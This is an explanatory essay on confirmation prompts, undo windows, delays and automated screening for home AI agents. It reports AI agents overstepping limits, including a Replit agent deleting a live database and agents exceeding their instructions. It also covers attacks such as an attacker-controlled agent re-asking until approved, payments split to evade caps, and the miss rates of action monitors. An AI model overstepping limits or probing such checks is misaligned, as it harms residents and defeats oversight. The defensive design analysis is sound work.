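Nobody has good figures for how often home agents attempt something harmful, so the formula is better at distinguishing very different cases than close ones. Even if one command in a hundred to the hall light were wrong and each mistake cost ten cents, a resident who caught every one would save a tenth of a cent per prompt, and no plausible correction to these numbers would justify asking.

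The formula leaves out harmless actions that the resident refuses by mistake. If she wrongly refused one harmless unlock request in a hundred, and each mistake cost $10 because someone had to wait in the rain, that would add about $0.10 to the average cost of a prompt. The early prompt's net value would fall from $0.14 to $0.04.

A prompt is also worth less when an automated check runs first. Among 1,053 commands, Anthropic's testers caught six that its check had missed. At that rate, a prompt would prevent about one cent of loss per unlock request.

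### What a needless question costs later

Each needless question takes seconds of the resident's time and makes her a little less likely to catch the next harmful action. If the catch rate fell in a straight line from 17% to 5% over fifty prompts, each prompt would lower it by 0.24 percentage points. For a later unlock request with $2 at stake, that would add about half a cent to the expected loss.

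The first of forty such prompts has this half-cent effect on each of the other thirty-nine, which adds about $0.19 to its cost. Its total cost is then $0.39, more than the $0.34 of loss it prevents. The household would be better off with thirty prompts than with forty, because the thirtieth prevents just over $0.20 of loss and every later one prevents less than it costs.

Prompts about trivial actions do more damage when a serious prompt follows, because the resident is less likely to catch a harmful request. Suppose an unlock request from an unknown number has a 1% chance of being harmful. A prompt about it is worth $3.40 at a catch rate of 17%, but only $1.00 after fifty prompts about lights. The prompts about lights therefore cost the household $2.40, in addition to taking up the resident's time.

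The straight line is a guess, and a simulation could use other curves. It also ignores recovery after a rest. Prompts about lights should reduce users' attention to an unlock request less when the request looks nothing like them.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a more general version of this choice for LookOut, a program that scanned emails in Microsoft Outlook for meetings to schedule. LookOut estimated from the text of each email how likely the user was to want an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details, whichever had the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

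A home agent has the same choice before preheating the oven at five. The values below are illustrative and use Horvitz's scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| What the agent does | The resident wants the oven on | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Preheats without asking | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If q is the chance that she wants the oven on, preheating is worth q, asking is worth 0.9q + 0.8(1 − q), and doing nothing is worth 0.4q + (1 − q). The agent should therefore do nothing when q is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and preheat when it is above 89%.

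Horvitz gives a fixed value to asking about something the user doesn't want, which works if she reads the question. If she approves without reading, the oven goes on anyway. If she refuses only 17% of the preheatings she doesn't want, the value of asking about one drops from the 0.8 in the table to about 0.14, and asking is no longer the best choice at any value of q. The agent should then preheat if q is above 62.5% and otherwise leave the oven off. With these values, asking is worth considering only if she refuses more than about a fifth of unwanted preheatings.

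The values also change with what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are absorbed in another task, so the agent should be more certain before it acts. LookOut delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and waited longer when the email was long. A home agent could hold a question about tomorrow's heating until the resident has stopped driving, but a question about someone at the door cannot wait.

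### The compliance budget

The worked example charged the same $0.20 for every prompt, but people's patience runs out. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the costs and benefits to themselves and those they perceived for the company. The researchers proposed that companies treat employees' willingness to comply as a budget and manage it as carefully as money.

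*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this work, adds that the perceived burden accumulates across tasks and that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost. According to Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009), Sasse also noted that the burden of the same demand varies between people and over time. A prompt that costs the resident two cents at her desk may cost her a dollar while she is bathing a child.

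*More is Not the Answer* (Herley, 2016) summarizes the idea that people who have used up their budget try to get around further demands. At home, this may be worse than skimming the next prompt, because a resident who taps "always allow" for the front door reduces the catch rate for every later unlock request to zero.

Changing the look of a prompt, which helps against habituation, won't give her back any patience. Only fewer or easier prompts do that.

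Several companies may also draw on the same budget. If the makers of the oven, the lock and the alarm each send a reasonable number of prompts, the total may still be too much for her, and no maker suffers when its own prompts leave her less patient with the others'. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) compares people who give security advice to villagers who overgraze a common pasture. A home platform that carries all the prompts could limit the total.

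The budget is a useful idea, but 17 interviews at two companies cannot show how large it is.

### When ignoring a warning is rational

In a 2009 paper, Herley argues that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. He holds that advice does more harm than good unless the reduction in the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the cost of the advice. This is almost the same rule as p × d × L > c, since p × d is the amount by which a prompt reduces the chance of harm.

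He considers an attack that affects 1% of users a year and makes each victim lose ten hours. That averages about six minutes per user a year, so even a precaution that always worked should take no more than about one second a day. He estimates that phishing affected 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss would be 2.22 minutes per user a year, while spending a minute a day checking web addresses would take 365 minutes, or 164 times as long.

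By the same arithmetic, a home with forty prompts a day, at five seconds each, spends about 20 hours a year on them, worth some $290 at $14.50 an hour, the rate Herley also uses. With a catch rate of 5%, the prompts would recover that cost only if the agent would otherwise cause about $5,900 of harm a year, so a resident whose agent is safer than that has good reason to resent them.

Some of Herley's evidence doesn't apply to homes. In his examples, banks covered nearly all the stolen money, so customers had little to gain from being careful. A resident bears the cost of a burglary or a flood, at least until her insurer pays. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. But a user who heeds a warning about a real attack may never learn that it was real, so such cases would be hard to find.

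### Rare and large losses

One objection is that people are bad at judging rare, large losses. A resident who has approved 1,000 unlock requests without a burglary may conclude that they are safe. Yet if one request in 1,000 were harmful, she would still have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful request among those 1,000, so her experience is weak evidence about the risk, however attentive she has been. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also cites experiments by Cockburn and colleagues in which people's biases about probability affected when they used or ignored a program's assistance.

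Herley's 2009 paper argues that security experts are no better informed than users. Experts warn of the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens, and few experts can show that people who follow their advice fare better. This is a fair criticism of warnings that exaggerate, but it is less convincing for house fires, because most people never have one and so cannot learn the average cost from experience.

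Herley replied differently in 2016. He conceded that users may underestimate the benefit of a precaution, but argued that this "hardly matters" if nobody can force them to take it. Designers should treat how people actually behave as a constraint.

That reply is useful to a developer because it means the resident's mistakes about risk are not a reason to send her more prompts. If she thinks the heater is harmless, she will approve the next request about it too. But Herley was writing mainly about advice and warnings that websites could not enforce, partly because nobody could define which links were suspicious. A rule such as "never heat an empty room above 25 degrees" is easy to define, and a platform can enforce it without asking anyone.

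The platform is also better placed than the resident to estimate p, because it can collect reports of harmful actions from many homes. Even so, an average in dollars can understate the harm. A household that can easily absorb a hundred losses of $2,000 might never recover from one of $200,000, and no sum makes up for a death. For such losses, the developer should set L well above the repair bill or not leave the decision to a prompt.

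### Where to check a long task

The formula treats each action separately, but an agent often performs a series of steps in which one mistake makes the later steps wrong too. Suppose a resident asks an agent to prepare the house for a holiday. She returns on 4 July, but the agent enters 9 July, so it schedules the heating, the blinds and the grocery delivery for the wrong date. If she checks only at the end, the agent has to redo most of the work, but checking every step takes her about as much effort as doing it all herself.

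Zhou and colleagues developed a model for choosing where to put the checks. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked checking only at the end, and most dealt with errors in the same four stages:

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result with what she asked for.
2. **Diagnose.** If something is wrong, she goes through the steps one by one until she finds the first error.
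3. **Correct.** She tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

The model uses the time each stage takes and the chance that the agent gets each step right. Once a step is wrong, the model counts all later steps as wrong too. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is 35%.

For each possible position of the next check, the model adds up the expected time:

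- the time to confirm the result at that point
- the chance that every step since the last check is right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step that might contain the first error, the chance that it does, multiplied by the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work and then finish the task

An algorithm starts from the final step, which the user always checks, and works backward to find the schedule with the lowest total. In one five-step example, a user who has confirmed step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5, but can skip step 4 because the agent is more reliable toward the end. In a simulated 16-step task, the schedule included a check at nearly every step when the agent's accuracy per step was 70% or lower, but only at the last step when it was 99%.

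The researchers then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, with checks either on the model's schedule or only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

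The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, but at the reliability the researchers assumed, only about two thirds of tasks would. When nothing goes wrong, the extra checks only take time. Sessions also lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would still read the checks after a month.

The model assumes that a user who checks a faulty result will notice the fault and find its source, so it has no catch rate. In the earlier study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though their task was to look for errors. A well-placed check would not help a resident who approves without reading.

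For a home, the more serious limitation is that the model minimizes time and ignores physical harm. It treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the step. Suppose that during the holiday task the agent unlocks the back door for a cat sitter a day early. If the agent is 99% reliable, the model may schedule only one check, at the end of the task, after the door is unlocked. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work add costs such as money and risk, and require checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. A developer could still use their model to schedule checks on steps the agent can safely repeat, and decide separately about steps whose damage the agent cannot reverse.

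## Undo windows, delayed execution and cancellable actions

People often notice a mistake just after approving it. In "Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo," published in *A List Apart* in 2007, the interface designer Aza Raskin therefore argued that software should offer an undo instead of a warning. People who have quit a program many times learn to close the window and click "OK" as a single gesture, so they answer the question before they think about it. An undo still works after they notice the mistake. Gmail, for example, deleted a message without asking and then offered a link to bring it back.

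Raskin also rejected warnings designed to prevent a habit from forming. He argued that people who have to type a name before deleting something concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to delete it. He offered no experiment, and Bravo-Lillo's team later found that retyping a field made people more likely to notice when it changed. But people can notice a change without reconsidering their decision, so Raskin may still be right about deletions. Platt went further in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* and wanted to abolish all confirmations, because he had never seen one make anybody click "No". Users of Claude Code, however, do refuse a small share of its prompts.

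Both men were writing about people who act for themselves. Someone who deletes the wrong file knows what they just did and can see the file disappear. If an agent opens a water valve while the resident is at work, she hasn't done anything herself, so she has no reason to suspect a mistake until she gets a notification or comes home and finds the water.

### Undo, delay and compensation

An *undo window* is a period after an action in which someone can reverse it. *Delayed execution* means holding an announced action for a set time so that someone can cancel it. Email's "undo send" is an example of delayed execution, because the program holds the message for a few seconds and removes the button once the message is sent. *Compensation* is a further action that makes up for one that nobody can reverse, such as changing the entry code after an agent has sent it to a stranger.

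*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no one outside must have seen or acted on the changed state. Changing a thermostat setting usually meets all three, but unlocking a door fails the last as soon as someone walks in.

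A command's name does not reliably indicate whether these conditions hold. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Plain text was restored in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Similarly, switching a smart plug off and on again may restart one heater and leave another on standby.

Even people who study reversibility find it hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 software tools, from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Sufi's final ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools and classed another 67 as harder to reverse. Their framework also puts changes to physical state in a class where the agent should ask every time. They were classifying software tools, but a home platform that applied this rule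 literally would have to ask for confirmation even to turn on a hall light.

### Checking an agent's work afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of undo to AI agents in *GoEX*. They propose "post-facto validation", in which users judge the result of an action after the agent has carried it out instead of approving the code beforehand. They argue that a result is easier to judge than the process behind it, just as tasting a cake is easier than checking the recipe, but concede that for something like an audit report the process may matter more.

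GoEX is a program that runs an agent's actions and tries to make them reversible. With a database, it can leave the changes uncommitted until the user accepts them, which guarantees that the user can undo them before then. It can also have the language model write a command that reverses the change, and test that command on a small mock database first. For online services, GoEX looks up the reverse of each action in a table. If the table has none, the model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked.

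Patil and colleagues admit that this last method guarantees nothing, and say their philosophy is to let the model be wrong at most once. One mistake may be tolerable for a chat message, but one failed attempt to close a valve could flood a kitchen. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. This would be practical in a home, where most devices accept only a few kinds of command.

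For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, GoEX relies on damage confinement, or limiting the harm an agent can do. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to her bank account. GoEX gives the agent access only to services that the user's request mentions, which it identifies by matching words in the request. This test is crude, because in a home, "Tell Dad the front door is freshly painted" would match "front door" even though the user only wants to pass on a message.

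Limits on time and quantity would suit a home better than an undo button because they work even if nobody reads a notice or presses anything. If a hose runs at 10 litres a minute, a valve that closes by itself after ten minutes would release 100 litres, compared with 4,800 if it stayed open for an eight-hour night.

### Recovery systems for agents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that combines delay, undo and prompts:

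1. **Staging.** YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's files. The agent works as if the changes were real, but the originals stay as they were until the user accepts the changes.
2. **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state.
3. **Gating.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. If she doesn't answer in time, it refuses.

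The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged the project. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks but accepted it in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, which the agent took for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held back the changes in all three, so a user could have rejected them.

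The experiment does not show how many users would have done so, because a program took the user's place. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easy to spot. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. This count covers permission requests but not the final review, where a tired user might accept everything at once.

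The reports of damaged files in the same study suggest how much an undo could help. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable and another 29% took considerable effort to repair. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the time of discovery was known, so many might have been able to undo it. But people who never notice a loss don't report it, so the true share is probably lower.

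A home platform cannot stage heat or water in this way, because an oven is either heating or not, but it could show what an action would do before carrying it out. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer this kind of preview, a "dry run". For example, before an agent changed the evening routine, the resident could see that the new version also unlocks the back door.

Other systems concentrate on compensation. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a task and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the system first retries a step after a temporary fault, then looks for an alternative, and only then rolls back the earlier steps, starting with those that depend on others. If a compensating action fails, the system returns an error. That may be enough for a wrong grocery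 order, but if a valve won't close, somebody has to go home to deal with it.

POLAR works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so that the user can inspect them. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer. A prompt could read, "Open the garden valve? Closing it later will not remove water already released." This would help a resident who reads it, though it makes the prompt longer.

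Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo what it has done in the house. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which software can always return to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the two no longer match, the recovery can itself cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat outside actions unless the system has recorded which ones took effect. For example, an agent restored to the moment before it opened the garage could send the command again, and on an opener with a single button, that might close the door on a car.

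A rollback also has to account for the agent's memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment but keeps a record of the failed attempt, so the agent can try something else. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that information kept from before a rollback may no longer be true. For example, an agent's memory might show that it turned the oven on but not that the rollback turned it off.

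There is little evidence on how well these mechanisms work over time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### Undo in a shared home

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a rollback system for homes, built before language-model agents were common. SafeHome treats a routine as a unit, so if a required device fails partway through, it reverses the earlier commands and notifies the user. It can undo "light on" by turning the light off, but it can't undo 15 minutes of sprinkling or the sound of a test alarm. It returns those devices to their earlier state unless the user has written a different instruction.

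Undoing an action can be the wrong choice even when the reversal works. One of SafeHome's example routines closes a window and then turns on the air conditioning. If the air conditioning fails, undoing the routine means reopening the window, perhaps in the rain or with nobody home. Similarly, undoing a "lock the door" command unlocks the door, so a platform that bars agents from unlocking doors must also bar them from undoing lock commands.

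Someone else may also change the device's settings before the user presses "undo". Suppose the agent raises the heating from 18 to 20 degrees, the resident's husband sets it to 22, and the resident then undoes the agent's change. If the platform restores the setting from before the agent's change, the heating drops to 18 and the husband's change is lost.

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with files. Restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later work in every case they tried. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the later change was in another paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both changes were on the same line. A thermostat setting is a single value, like one line of a file, so the platform should ask before undoing a setting that someone has since changed.

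*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that control smart homes, includes an instruction to undo a recent change to one device and then adjust a fan. A good score shows that an agent can find and reverse its last command, but not that a resident would notice a mistake in time to give the instruction.

### Six commands compared

Whether undo or a delay makes sense depends on how soon the harm begins. The answers below are illustrative and assume that an agent sends the command.

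| Command | When harm can begin | What the resident can reverse | What a delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light off | At once if someone is on the stairs, otherwise hardly ever | The light, but not a fall | Irritation, because people expect lights to respond |
| Thermostat up two degrees | After hours, as a higher bill | The setting, but not the energy used | A few minutes in a cooler room |
| Oven on | Within minutes if something is inside or on top | The heating, though the oven stays hot | A later dinner |
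| Water valve open | Within seconds if a pipe or hose is open | The valve, but not the water released | Usually little |
| Door unlocked | As soon as someone opens it | The lock, but not an entry | Someone waits outside, or cannot get out |
| Alarm disarmed | Whenever an intruder arrives | The setting, but not a missed break-in | The siren may go off on the resident |

The thermostat is the best candidate for an undo window. The resident has hours to notice that the house is too warm, and she will feel it even if she ignores her phone. An undo window is less suitable for a command that turns the heating off on a freezing night, because the pipes could burst by morning.

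The light needs neither a delay nor a notice, because anyone in the room can see that it is off and turn it back on. A delay would protect the person on the stairs only if she read the notice on her way down.

Giving the resident time to cancel may not make the oven start any later. An agent that preheats it at five has usually scheduled this by four, and can announce the plan while the resident still has time to remember the plastic tray inside. This works for anything the agent schedules in advance, but not for last-minute requests, such as one from a courier at the door.

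The direction of a command affects whether it can be delayed. A one-minute delay is normally acceptable for opening the valve, but not for closing it during a leak. If a platform delayed every valve command by a minute, the hose in the earlier example would release another 10 litres, and a burst main would release far more.

Unlocking the door is the hardest case because an undo window is almost useless once a stranger is inside. Only delaying the unlock can stop him, but the delay also makes every welcome visitor wait. After the alarm is disarmed, the resident may have all night to undo it or only a few seconds, and cannot know which. If a thief tricked the agent into disarming it, there is probably little time because he is likely already at the door.

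### Delays in burglar alarms

Burglar alarms used delays long before home agents did. When someone opens the front door of a house with the alarm set, the panel gives them time to disarm it before the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds, the panel may wait again before contacting the monitoring centre.

The American standard CP-01 sets both delays for alarm panels. Security Sales & Integration's *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control* reports that the panel should wait 30 seconds by default before it contacts the monitoring centre, with a range of 15 to 45 seconds, so that the user can cancel a false alarm. According to the text of the standard quoted in the article, the default entry delay is also 30 seconds, and installers can extend it to at least four minutes.

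These delays have an advantage over an agent's notice because the person who can cancel is usually standing in the hall, where she can hear the panel's signal, and she knows whether she is allowed to be there. A resident at work who gets a message about her front door may not hear it and cannot see who is outside.

The delays also help burglars. With both at their defaults, an intruder who comes through the front door has a minute before the panel contacts anyone. Security Sales & Integration's *Proposed CP-01 Panel Standard Changes Endorsed by SIAC* reports that a later revision let installers set the wait before contacting the centre to zero. The default stayed at 30 seconds, but a household that fears a break-in more than a false alarm can now have the centre alerted immediately.

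It is unclear how many false dispatches the delays prevent. The Security Industry Association's *ANSI/SIA CP-01-2019* (2019) states that the standard's purpose is to reduce false alarms. The trade magazine SDM quotes a claim that the industry saw a "significant reduction in false alarms" after the first version came out, but the claim includes no figure. The standard also introduced several changes at once, so the claim cannot show what the delays contributed. Delays can also lead to false alarms, since a user who is still at the keypad when a 30-second delay ends sets off the siren. An expert quoted by Security Sales & Integration counts arming and disarming methods, including delays, among the leading causes of false alarms.

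If an agent holds every disarm command for a minute so that the resident can cancel it, and the alarm's entry delay is 30 seconds, the siren will sound before the command takes effect. A developer who adds a delay to an agent has to check which other timers are already running.

### When nobody cancels

A delayed action goes ahead unless someone cancels it, whereas an action that needs confirmation doesn't happen if nobody answers the prompt. A delay is therefore more convenient for harmless commands, which need no tap, but riskier for harmful ones. It prevents harm only if the resident sees the notice in time and correctly decides to cancel.

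The cost model for prompts needs a small change to cover this. A delay is worth having when

p × s × j × L > w

As before, p is the chance that the action is harmful and L is the loss that cancelling would avoid. The resident sees the notice in time with probability s and, if the action is harmful, then cancels it with probability j. Waiting causes a loss of w.

In the earlier unlock example, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful request causes a loss of $2,000. Suppose she cancels a fifth of the harmful requests she sees. Waiting costs the visitor $14.50 an hour.

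| Length of delay | Notices seen in time | Average loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | $0.20 | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| Two minutes | 80% | $0.32 | $0.48 | −$0.16 |

The longer delay lets residents stop more harmful requests, but the drawbacks of the extra wait outweigh that benefit. These shares are guesses, and no experiment seems to have measured how quickly residents read such notices. When the agent has planned an action hours ahead, waiting has almost no downside (w is close to zero), so almost any delay passes the test.

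Notices about delayed actions cause fatigue too. Forty messages a day that say "Heating goes up in one minute. Cancel?" look much like forty prompts, and a resident can ignore them without tapping anything. If habituation spreads between similar notifications, as it seemed to in the browser experiments, she will miss a notice about the door. A delay might keep her more attentive than prompts would, because she has to do less, but nobody appears to have tested this.

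A user may also see the right notice and draw the wrong conclusion. "Front door unlocks for courier in 30 seconds" looks fine to someone expecting a parcel. The delay gives her time to think but no new reason to doubt the courier. A picture from the door camera, or the fact that the request came from an unknown number, would help her judge the request better than another 30 seconds would.

Some commands should never be delayed. One reader of Raskin's article objected that delaying email would annoy people who send urgent messages. A delay in unlocking a door during a fire could kill someone. Anyone inside must be able to open the door by hand immediately, whatever the agent or the platform is doing. If the household also wants the lock to open for firefighters, a working smoke alarm should be able to cancel the delay. A text message about a fire should not be able to cancel it, because a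 burglar could send one.

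## Confirmation tiers that allow for habituation

Neither an undo window nor a delay does much to stop a stranger at the front door, so a person still has to approve or refuse some commands before they run. A platform that puts unlock requests in its "ask first" tier relies on residents to read them. If residents refuse only one harmful request in twenty, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the tier protects the door little better than a notice would.

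*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none that combined strong protection with little effort for the user. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, which protects well but tires people. Granting permission for a whole session takes less effort but lets the agent do more without asking. The researchers judged the levels of protection and effort themselves and did not measure either.

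### Asking seldom

Prompts about lamps weaken the resident's response to prompts about doors, so the easiest fix is to remove the lamp prompts. A platform could also let the agent set the heating anywhere between 16 and 22 degrees without asking. Programmers get a similar benefit from a sandbox. The same study cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions removed 84% of Claude Code's prompts.

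Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the harmful actions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, simulated the choice of when to prompt, using computer programs in place of people. They assumed that each prompt in a session made the next approval more likely. At their middle setting for fatigue, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system asked about nothing, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, actions that needed no approval accounted for 25 of the 31 percentage points. The ranking changes with the assumed fatigue, so developers can't use these percentages to decide how often to ask.

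A limit also has to cover repeated actions. An agent that may raise the heating by two degrees without asking could do so five times. In the simulation, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded until the system started counting the total over ten minutes.

An agent under an attacker's control could also keep asking until the resident gives in. Against one simulated approver, this always worked when the system set no limits. It still worked 45% to 60% of the time when the system showed one prompt at a time and stopped accepting requests after three refusals. Kodathala and colleagues examined seven approval mechanisms in software for building agents, and none limited the number of requests. After a resident refuses an unlock request, a home platform could reject further unlock requests from the same source for the rest of the evening. If she refused by mistake, she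 could still unlock the door herself.

### Approving a plan in place of its steps

A resident going away for the night could approve the agent's whole plan instead of answering a prompt for every blind and radiator. She would decide while already thinking about the trip. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which may mean they read plans more carefully.

However, a plan shows less detail, and circumstances may change before the agent carries it out. The platform should therefore run only the listed steps, with the listed settings, and ask again if a step or setting changes. Otherwise, approving "prepare the house" would amount to a broad standing permission.

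Devin, a coding agent, has users approve its plan and later review the finished code. That review catches mistakes before the code takes effect, but at home, a review after a door is unlocked would come too late. A plan that includes unlocking a door should therefore name the visitor and the time.

### Standing permissions that are narrow and expire

Permissions tend to grow because people click "always allow" and rarely revoke it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* names only two products that support any narrowing of what an agent may do. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database, which the paper attributes to an overly broad configuration.

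Kodathala and colleagues designed a narrower kind of permission, which the system builds from an action the user has just approved. It fixes the recipient but lets an amount vary up to a cap. The permission covers one tool in one session, allows a limited number of uses and then expires. A version for the home might be "unlock the front door for the cleaner, once each Tuesday between 9:00 and 9:30, for four weeks".

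Even a narrow permission can make an attack more likely to succeed if people grant it carelessly. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to use a permission for a new recipient. When the approver read the main details but sometimes overlooked a change, offering permissions cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. When the approver accepted 30% of prompts unread, offering permissions raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because a careless "yes" also covered later actions. A home platform should therefore keep "always allow" out of the prompt and offer it in the settings, where the resident has to choose a door, a person and a time.

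Renewing expired permissions also takes effort. If the cleaner's permission ends on a Monday night, the cleaner will be locked out on Tuesday morning. A reminder the day before would prevent this, but a resident who gets many reminders may renew permissions as automatically as she approves prompts.

Platforms can also cancel old permissions when the situation changes. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic drops rules that would let Claude run almost any code, such as a rule allowing every Python command, and keeps narrow ones. A home platform could likewise cancel a permission such as "always allow the front door" when someone connects a new agent.

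### Automated screening

An automated check like the one in Claude Code typically has several stages. Fixed rules allow harmless commands, such as reading a temperature. A fast filter screens the rest, and a slower review covers only what the filter flags.

Anthropic published error rates for its two-stage check. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Adding the slower review cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The full check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. None of these figures comes from home devices.

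The stricter setting may suit a home better for the few commands that could do serious harm. If 11 such commands reached the fast filter in a week, then at Anthropic's rate it would wrongly flag about one. The platform could pass that command to the resident instead of running a second review that might let a dangerous command through.

Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so an agent can't get a command approved by arguing for it. In the courier example, the check would receive a command to unlock the door but no request from the resident to let anybody in. It would also lack useful facts, such as a delivery notice in her email.

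Automated checks aren't subject to confirmation fatigue. According to a summary of Anthropic's results by the software company Hyrax, an automated check blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate throughout a session. But a check can make the same mistake in thousands of homes.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* claims that no product had adopted risk-adaptive screening, in which the system asks a person only when it judges the risk to be high. That claim was too strong even in April 2026. According to the study's appendix, OpenAI's Codex approximated this approach and Cursor asked about actions above a risk threshold. Anthropic had also released auto mode as a research preview in March.

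Later releases contradict the claim. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that OpenAI added to Codex in late April to approve or deny actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans.

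These checks reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Claw Times relays an OpenAI example in which the reviewer handled 720 actions that would otherwise have interrupted users. It rejected seven, and three of those led to a question to the user. Both companies sell the products they describe, and few interruptions don't show that the check stopped the right actions.

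The trade-off between fatigue and security therefore remains, although these products handle it better than constant prompts do. The user reads less and relies more on a check that is sometimes wrong. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and controlling a front door belongs in the same category.

### A distinct act for the top tier

Approving the most serious actions should feel different from approving the rest. A platform could require confirmation on a second device, such as a fingerprint scan on a phone, or a button press on the appliance itself.

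The evidence for requiring approval on a second device is weaker than one might expect. Kodathala and colleagues compared approval on a separate phone with approval on the computer that ran the agent. The results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack, approver and settings, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions.

But no attacker controlled the computer's screen in these experiments, and that is the main danger a separate phone guards against. The approvers were also simulated, so the experiments couldn't show whether picking up another device makes people pay more attention. A phone improves security if the agent's computer is compromised, but its effect on habituation is unknown.

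Requiring physical presence should protect better against distant attackers, because they can't press a button in the hall remotely. It suits actions that a resident has little reason to take from elsewhere, such as disabling the oven's shutoff or removing the door's PIN. It doesn't suit a resident who is two hundred kilometres away and wants to unlock the door for her father. In that case, the platform could require her fingerprint and show her the door camera's picture.

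As with swiping, daily use would probably turn either act into a habit, so the top tier has to stay small.

### Hard blocks

A hard block protects a resident who no longer reads prompts, but the warfarin trial showed that it can also stop something people need. Hossain and colleagues measured both effects in software agents, using a program that tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. With one small language model, the program reduced the number of harmful actions that took effect from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack, and the number of harmless tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

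Far fewer harmless tasks succeeded when the program lacked information, because it blocked whatever it couldn't assess. When it saw only part of the agent's activity, just 76.7% of harmless tasks succeeded. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what information is missing. For example, a platform that doesn't know whether a smart plug powers a lamp or a heater should ask.

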